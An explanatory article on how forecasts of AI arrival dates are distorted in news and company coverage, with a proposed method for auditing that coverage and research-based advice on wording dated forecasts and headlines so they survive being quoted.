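Several outlets repeated these statements. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* and Fast Company (2024) covered the first essay, and Fortune (2026) covered the second. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Suggests Strategic AI Framework to U.S. Government* and AiNews.com's *Anthropic Urges U.S. Action on AI Security, Economy, and Infrastructure* covered the recommendations. Lockwood lists Amodei's dates, among others, on a personal website.

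| Original statement | Repetition | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: "as early as 2026", or "much longer" | The Decoder: possible in 2026, "but says it could take much longer" | Nothing important |
| Same essay | Fast Company: "could show up as early as 2026, Amodei believes" | The sentence leaves out the later possibility |
| Same essay | Lockwood: "expects superintelligence 'as early as 2026'" | The early bound became an expectation |
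| Same essay | Anthropic's website: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | The early bound became the expected date |
| Anthropic's submission: "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | *Anthropic Urges U.S. Action*: "could emerge as early as 2026 or 2027" | "Late" disappeared |
| Anthropic's website: "late 2026 or early 2027" | Blockchain.News: Amodei "anticipates the emergence" of powerful AI "by late 2026 or early 2027" | The company's expected date became Amodei's deadline |
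| Amodei, 2026: "as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | Fortune: "as soon as the next one to two years" | The sentence leaves out the later possibility |

The clearest case in AI of the mistake in the Atlantic headlines is on Anthropic's website, which cites *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source of the expectation, although the essay contains no such expectation. Blockchain.News and AiNews.com both described the same policy document, but the Blockchain.News story uses the website's dates and wording, while the AiNews.com story keeps the "could" from the submission itself. How certain each story sounded seems to have depended on which version its writer had read.

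"We expect" may still have been a fair description of Amodei's view by then. In January 2025, in an essay on export controls, he had written that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". The website could therefore have described his view roughly correctly while citing the wrong source for it. Someone can accept "as early as 2026" and still expect powerful AI in 2040, so the phrase doesn't mean the same as "2026–2027", although Lockwood treats the two as effectively the same.

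These statements don't show how likely Anthropic thought the early date was. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, compares the three wordings. The submission says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Redwood Research takes to imply a chance of perhaps 80% before January 2029. An 80% chance by then is consistent with a chance of only 25% by early 2027. Redwood Research assumes that Anthropic meant about 50% for early 2027, and itself estimates about 6%. It would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI were still obviously incapable of such work at the start of July 2027, so nobody can score it yet.

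The second essay counts from the present, which makes a forecast look unchanged when its date has moved. Amodei introduces "1–2 years away" with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", but that essay named 2026, and one to two years from January 2026 is early 2027 to early 2028.

According to a May 2026 article in The Decoder, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his median date is in 2028. Summarizing his forecast as "AI will build its own successor by 2028" would omit the roughly 40% chance that it won't happen by the end of that year, and "as early as 2027" would omit that he thought it probably wouldn't happen by then.

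OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a target. When the company announced it in 2025, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki spoke of "internal goals and goal timelines" and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Redwood Research calls the date a "prediction/goal" and says it is unclear how much of it is a prediction. OpenAI hasn't given a probability for the date, so a reporter can't call it a median or say that OpenAI expects to succeed by then. A company may also set an ambitious goal to make its staff work faster.

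Words about the quality of the evidence are the easiest to lose when a forecast is repeated. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. One outlet reported this as "within two years". The arithmetic is right, but the outlet left out "some tentative extrapolations". Those words mean that other extrapolations may disagree and that the researchers don't put much weight on these ones.

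### When a late median hides the early years

Most of the distortions so far make AI sound closer or more certain. A median can also make it sound further away if readers conclude that nothing will happen before that date. PYMNTS's "Could Arrive by 2047" could lead to this mistake. People tend to use "could" for the extremes of a range, so a reader might take 2047 for the earliest plausible date, although the survey gave a 50% chance of an earlier arrival.

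A table in ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) gives the "consensus" of academic researchers as "50% probability of AGI between 2040–2050", citing eight surveys. Read literally, this means a 50% chance that AGI arrives during that decade, and it leaves the chance of an earlier arrival unstated. The survey figures are probably cumulative, giving a 50% chance that AGI arrives by around that decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median estimate of a one-in-two chance "around 2040-2050", rising to nine in ten by 2075. These probabilities are cumulative, so the one-in-two chance includes arrival before 2040.

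The same table lists Amodei's date as "AGI likely by 2026–2027" and gives a Metaculus date of about November 2033 without naming the statistic. Another row, from a forecasting group, gives a 10% chance by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. These rows appear under a headline saying that AGI is only three years away. A reader who compares them is comparing different statistics and probably different events.

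Portfolio explains that 2042 is a 50% date, but its passage on timing gives no earlier percentile. An earlier percentile can be much closer. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047, but the 10% date was only four years away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts' answers imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, eleven years before the median that a short report would quote. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, written after somebody had misinterpreted his views, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Quoting only 2034 would leave out the 25% chance by 2027, which matters most to anyone planning for the next year or two.

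There is also some reason to think the panel's dates are too late. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is only one benchmark, and a wrong forecast for 2026 is fairly weak evidence about 2050, but it makes the early part of the panel's range harder to dismiss.

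These outlets leave out the probability of dates before the median, but none of them says those years are safe. Anthropic's website and Computerworld, by contrast, made claims that the original forecasts don't support. The omission is harder to spot than an unsupported claim, and it could easily be more common than these examples suggest.

### Planning for the whole range

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly everyone outside it understands the evidence less well. Anyone who disagrees with an equally good judge should expect to be the one who is wrong about half the time.

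His second reason is that many of these experts are individually very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median year was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

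Ord thinks officials are likely to misuse this uncertainty. Some will pick whichever date suits them, because the experts can't rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything but crude measures.

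Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI (AI that brings civilization-wide changes), when the world would be least ready. But he also thinks that people who already work on AI risk undervalue projects that take five years or more. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have any effect would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Plans that depend on today's leaders, companies and technology would be less useful if transformative AI arrived in 2035.

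One objection to planning for the whole range is that work aimed at an early arrival does more good. Fewer people are working on the problem now, the risks may be greater if AI comes soon, and such work is often still useful if AI comes late, while a plan for 2040 does little good in 2028. Ord partly agrees, and adds that the current shortage of people can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. His case for taking the whole range seriously seems strong for anyone without special knowledge. It doesn't settle how to divide the effort, because that also depends on how bad it would be to be ready too early or too late, as does the rule for choosing a date to be ready by.

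A broad forecast is hard to give in conversation, so people often say that they have "a two-year timeline". In the LessWrong post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, the author considers which statistic they mean. The author's first guess was the mean, but that doesn't work if AGI might never arrive. The other options are the median, another percentile, or the mean of only the cases in which AGI does arrive. The author thinks most people mean the median, but one commenter usually thinks of the mode, which makes their timelines sound shorter.

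The choice makes a large difference. If the speaker's forecast has the same shape as the invented one used throughout, and AGI is certain to arrive eventually, "two years" could mean any of these:

| What "two years" refers to | Median wait | Chance of AGI within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.3 years | 67% |
| Median | 2 years | 50% |
| Mode | 4.5 years | 18% |
| 10th percentile | 6.3 years | 10% |

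Two people who both say "two years" could have medians five years apart, and people who agree completely could give different numbers. Before repeating such a figure, listeners need to ask what event it refers to and how likely the forecaster thinks that event is by then.

### What an audit of the coverage would need

Nobody seems to have done a proper audit of how often people distort AI forecasts. The closest thing is the AI 2027 team's clarification, in which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) named articles with "substantial errors". They were complaining about coverage of their own forecast and didn't count the accurate articles, so their list can't show how common such errors are.

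An audit should start with a fixed list of forecasts, chosen before anyone looks at the coverage. The list should include early dates, such as Amodei's, and late medians, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, so that both kinds of distortion can appear. The researchers would then collect every story from a set period, in certain news databases and languages, that mentions one of these forecasts and a year. The period should be long because old forecasts can return to the news, as the 2023 AI Impacts survey did when a journal published it. If there are too many stories, the researchers should take a random sample. They should count reprints of an agency story separately from original reporting, since otherwise one mistake could be counted fifty times. They should also sample policy documents separately.

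Two coders should then independently compare each repetition with the original, without knowing the outlet's name or what the researchers expect to find. They should record whether the event, the statistic, the condition and the stated confidence stayed the same. They should code headlines and articles separately, because articles often correct errors in their headlines. Mixing in some invented pairs, both accurate and inaccurate, would show whether the coders can spot errors.

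When errors are rare, the percentage of stories on which the coders agree can overstate their reliability. Suppose each coder marks 10% of the stories as wrong and they agree on 90% of all the stories. Two people who each marked 10% at random would agree on 82%, so Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, would be only 0.44. The researchers would have to improve their instructions to the coders before relying on the counts.

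The audit should count each kind of error separately and report it as a share of the stories where it could occur. A writer can misuse an early bound only if the forecast has one, so the share for that error should include only stories about such forecasts. Otherwise a sample with many surveys and few ranges would make the error look rarer than it is. If the true share is about 20%, researchers need roughly 246 stories to estimate it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. If they check 100 stories and find no cases, the true share could still be as high as about 3%.

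## Writing a dated forecast that can be repeated correctly

An audit would count the mistakes after people had made them. Forecasters, press officers and reporters can prevent many of them by writing a forecast that stays true when somebody shortens it. Six steps help:

1. Name the event precisely enough that a reader could tell whether it had happened.
2. Give the chance that it will have happened by the end of two or three named years.
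3. Give the median date with both ends of the range, and the probability that the range covers.
4. State the chance that the event never happens, the other conditions, and the date of the forecast itself.
5. Find the sentence that people are most likely to quote, and make it true alone.
6. Check the headline against that sentence.

The invented forecast used earlier could be written like this: "The event has a 9% chance of happening by the end of 2030, 45% by the end of 2040 and 70% by the end of 2060. It has a 20% chance of never happening."

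Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure. Most of the evidence for the separate steps comes from forecasts of amounts, such as inflation or sports scores. Only the hurricane research below is about when something will happen.

### Chances by named years

The first step is to name the exact event, because a date is almost meaningless without it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" were about 70 years apart.

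The case for stating probabilities outright is that many people can't work them out from a range. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, tested six ways of showing an inflation forecast on 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The fan chart had a central line with shaded bands covering 70% and 90% of likely outcomes, while the range had a central line and two dotted lines covering 99%. The researchers asked for the most likely value, and for the chance that inflation would fall between two given figures. The public's results were roughly these:

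| Format | Found the most likely value | Gave the right probability |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 80% | the chart doesn't show one |
| Fan chart | 79% | 50% |
| Range | 81% | 17% |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 74% | 42% |
| Speedometer dial | 86% | 42% |
| Dots for nine forecasters | 78% | the chart doesn't show one |

The 17% makes the range look slightly worse than it was, because the researchers did not count some answers they considered understandable. But even with the fan chart, half the public got the probability wrong. Leaving out the uncertainty was no better, since about half of those who saw a single forecast thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty.

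A reader who is told "9% by the end of 2030" doesn't have to work anything out. This is an inference from McMahon and colleagues' inflation charts, and they didn't test it. Their fan charts show how uncertain an amount is at each date. The equivalent for an event would be a curve showing the chance that it has happened by each year, which they didn't test either.

How many years a forecast should name is a matter of judgement. If it names only one, readers may take that year for the expected date, and more than three are hard to repeat. An early year, a year near the median and a late year cover most of what a planner needs.

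### Numbers instead of "unlikely"

Eight experiments with 4,150 participants suggest a drawback to writing that the event is "unlikely" by 2030, as a forecaster might prefer to do. In one of them, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, 2025) showed 802 British residents one of four IPCC statements about warming of 3°C. They then asked each participant to estimate how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree, and to say whether the statement made them think about the warming happening or not happening.

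| Wording | Scientists expected to agree | Participants who thought about it happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is "unlikely" | 42 | 34% |
| There is "a small probability" | 59 | 75% |
| There is "a 10–33% probability" | 62 | 79% |
| It is "likely" that it will not happen | 40 | 39% |

People took "unlikely" and the positive phrases to mean about the same probability, usually 15–24%, so the difference comes from the wording. In another experiment, 60% of participants who completed a sentence about an "unlikely" rise in sea level chose a figure outside the range the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". If people treat dates the same way, "unlikely by 2037" could lead them to think 2037 is outside the forecast.

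The experiment closest to a dated forecast used newspaper headlines about what might happen "by 2050". Its 414 participants thought more scientists would agree when the headline had "a small possibility" than when it had "unlikely". But the year was the same in both versions, and nobody had to say when they expected anything to happen.

These results may not apply to every event. Someone who already expects 3°C of warming could reasonably doubt that many scientists would call it unlikely. Similarly, in another of the experiments, the wording of a temperature forecast changed how much agreement people perceived when the forecast was for less warming than they expected, but not when it was for more. The effect on worry is also unclear, since "unlikely" made people less concerned in that experiment but not in the one with 802 participants.

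Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability". A number seems even better for a dated forecast, because it did at least as well as the positive phrase in their comparison and numerical probabilities don't seem to produce the extremity effect.

### The middle and both ends

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, found no sign that giving a range makes people ignore a forecaster, in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted a number, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw an adviser's best guess, with or without a range, and chose which of the two numbers to submit for a cash bonus.

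In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, at about three percentage points in the sports studies. In a study about other people's preferences, people chose the adviser 41% of the time with an interval and 35% without one, and it made no difference whether the interval covered 75% or 95%.

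In one study that did involve a date, participants predicted on 10 July 2020 how many confirmed COVID-19 deaths the United States would have by 1 August. But the date was fixed and only the number of deaths was uncertain. Overall, people moved slightly further towards a model's best guess when they also saw its interval. Those whose own guess was already inside the interval moved less when they saw it, going 37% of the way towards the model's figure compared with 43% when they didn't see it.

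Gaertig and Simmons describe that comparison as exploratory, and most of their other studies don't show the same reversal. The comparison still suggests a risk for dated forecasts. Someone who already expects a collapse in 2037 and then reads "2037–2109" will see their date in the range and may find no reason to change it. Including the median and the chance of a collapse by 2037 would show them that their date is near the early extreme.

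A wide range can also make a forecaster look ignorant. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues (2019) showed people forecasts from two invented teams of scientists. For example, one team expected warming of 1.1–6.4°C and the other 2.2–5.4°C. Overall, 45% of participants saw the narrow range as more certain, and 26% the wide one. When asked which forecast was more likely to be correct, only about 40% chose the wide range, although it contained every value in the narrow one.

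This seems to conflict with the finding that a 95% interval is as persuasive as a 75% one. The results probably differ because the climate participants compared two ranges with no probabilities attached, whereas the advice studies gave each person one kind of range and stated its probability. Løhre and colleagues mention another study in which people saw the probabilities, and most called a wide 90% range more certain than a narrow 50% one. So a forecaster shouldn't publish "2037–2109" without saying what probability the range covers.

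They suggest giving a narrow range and a wide one together, and admit that this makes a complicated subject even more complicated. For a dated forecast, that could mean giving five dates: the median and the ends of a 50% range and an 80% range. These fit in a table or graphic but are too many for a sentence, which could instead give the probability that the event will happen by each of three named years and convey much of the same information.

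Narrowing the range to look more certain would be a mistake, partly because showing a range can keep people's expectations closer to the forecast after it misses. In the second part of their work, McMahon and colleagues collected about 1,600 sets of answers from people who forecast inflation, saw a central bank's forecast and then learned that the bank had been wrong about the first year. Before the miss, people who saw a single forecast had expectations for the final year that were 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's than those of people who saw a fan chart, which shows a range. After a miss that took inflation away from where the bank expected it to go, the fan chart group stayed closer, by 0.05 points on average and by 0.25 points after large upward misses.

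The advantage was no longer statistically significant after the bank issued a new forecast, so the protection may be brief. Forecasters who publish dates have a similar problem, because most early dates pass without the event. Readers would plausibly forgive this more easily if they had seen the whole range, but these experiments tested only inflation forecasts.

The same participants were badly overconfident. When asked for bounds that would "almost certainly" contain the true figure, most gave a range narrower than the one that covered the middle half of past inflation. Seeing a 90% fan chart widened their ranges somewhat, while a 70% chart had a smaller and less consistent effect. That is a reason to publish the wider range if there is room for only one.

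### Labels for times and dates

The best evidence on how to show when something will happen comes from tests of the US hurricane maps. In 2016, researchers surveyed emergency managers and broadcast meteorologists along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts about draft maps of when tropical-storm-force winds could arrive. Berg (2017), in *NHC’s Experimental Arrival of Tropical-Storm-Force Winds Graphics*, reports that 73% preferred a specific label, such as "Monday 2 pm", to a general one, such as "Monday afternoon", and that 84% preferred labels on the boundary lines to labels in the areas between them.

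Some draft maps used shading to show timing, and 29% of the emergency managers thought it showed wind strength. Since people who plan for storms professionally made this mistake, a public timeline with darker colours for more probable years would probably confuse many readers. Lines labelled with a date and a chance, such as "10% by spring 2031", are safer.

The percentages are uncertain because only 79 of the 659 people contacted replied. The 73% and 84% also measure what people liked, not what they understood.

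The label on the hurricane map can be exact without implying that the winds will arrive at that moment, because it marks a boundary with a stated chance on one side of it. The year 2057 in the Atlantic paper looked like a date for the event itself, so a preference for exact labels doesn't contradict the reviewer who thought "around the year 2057" too precise.

Berg illustrates the maps with Hurricane Matthew. Early on Monday 3 October 2016, someone who took the official forecast as certain would have found no arrival time for West Palm Beach, Florida, and the table of wind probabilities gave a three-day window. The new maps would have given midnight at the start of Thursday as the earliest reasonable time and 2 pm on Thursday as the most likely. The winds began at 5 pm that day. One success picked for a talk is weak evidence of the maps' accuracy, but it shows how much more useful two labelled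 times can be than no time or a three-day window.

### "Never" and other conditions

A chance of "never" causes a practical problem with the third step. In the invented forecast, a 20% chance of "never" removes the 90th percentile date, so the usual 80% range has no late end. The forecaster has two options:

- Give a range that covers less. The 50% range still exists, because its late end needs only a 75% chance. It runs from autumn 2034 to autumn 2074, around a median at the start of 2043.
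- Give the 80% range on the assumption that the event happens eventually, which is late 2030 to the start of 2065.

The first option is safer because the second is true only with its "if", which can get dropped when the forecast is repeated. Even the Forecasting Research Institute gave its median for AGI without the condition in one of its own headings.

None of the experiments described here tested how to tell readers the chance that an event will never happen. Putting it next to the chance for the latest year at least lets them check that the probabilities add up. In the example, 70% by the end of 2060 and 20% for "never" leave 10% for a later date.

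Other conditions probably survive best at the start of the sentence, where removing them takes deliberate editing, as in "If the trend since 1924 continues, …". The date of the forecast belongs there too, because forecasts get revised. In 2025 AI 2027's dates were moved later, and in 2026 they were moved earlier. A forecaster should also name calendar years instead of writing "in two years", because that phrase refers to a different year depending on when someone repeats it.

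Some forecasts can't go through all these steps. The Atlantic interval gives no probability for any year, so a press officer who wrote "a 2.5% chance by 2037" would be inventing the figure. The press officer should skip the second step and give the central estimate and the interval, labeled as such.

### The sentence that people will quote

Reporters found 2025 in the first sentence of the press release about the Atlantic study, so that sentence needed the most care. A writer can test such a sentence by reading it alone and asking whether it is still true and when a reader would expect the event. "It could happen as early as 2030" is still true alone, but someone who reads nothing else may well expect the event in 2030.

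The hurricane maps show how easily even a careful forecast can fail the first test. The National Hurricane Center describes the early map as showing the period that users "can safely assume will be free from tropical-storm-force winds". In the next sentence, it explains that the winds have up to a 1-in-10 chance of starting in that period. Anyone who quotes only the first sentence leaves out that risk and presents the period as safe.

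When the maps came into use, News4JAX's *hurricane wind arrival time maps premiere this season* told viewers in Florida that the early map showed a 1-in-10 chance of the winds reaching storm force "at a certain time". The map shows a 1-in-10 chance that they will arrive *before* that time. In a survey the story cited, only two out of three people had read the maps correctly.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if the probability and the word "by" or "before" are next to the date. In "a 9% chance by the end of 2030 and a 45% chance by the end of 2040", each half is also still true when quoted alone. If a sentence needs its second half to correct its first, someone will eventually repeat the first half without the second.

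### Three headlines rewritten

The last step is to ask the same two questions about the headline, ideally of a colleague who hasn't read the story. The rewrites below use only what each writer could have known at the time:

| Original | Rewrite | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests | Disputed study puts Atlantic currents' tipping point around mid-century | 10, now 9 |
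| AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047 | AI researchers see 10% chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 9, now 17 |
| He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027 (translated) | AI 2027 author now gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, not 2028 | 9, now 16 |

The Atlantic rewrite is one word shorter but takes up slightly more space. It names the correct event and gives the central estimate instead of the early bound. It loses the familiar name "Gulf Stream", the drama of "collapse" and a date two years away, and "disputed" makes the study sound less important. It also leaves out the interval, so the article's first paragraph should include it, along with the assumption that the trend since 1924 continues. "Mid-century" was fair for 2057, but a headline using the corrected estimate would need "the 2060s".

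The survey rewrite is almost twice as long, and many sites would have to shorten it, but it tells readers about the early years, which the original omitted. It may also be more interesting, because a 10% chance within a few years is bigger news than a possibility decades away. An editor who has room for only one date could write "AI researchers see even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2047", which is accurate but again omits the early years. Neither version has room for the condition that science continues without major disruption, or for the much later date that the same researchers gave for occupations.

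The third rewrite compares the same statistic for the same event, which most of the stories about a delay did not do. It is seven words longer and leaves out the end of humanity. Readers also have to know what AGI is, and the forecast needs a date beside it because the author has changed it again since January 2026. Few people would click on this headline, and an editor might fairly decide that a change of two or three years in one man's median doesn't merit one.
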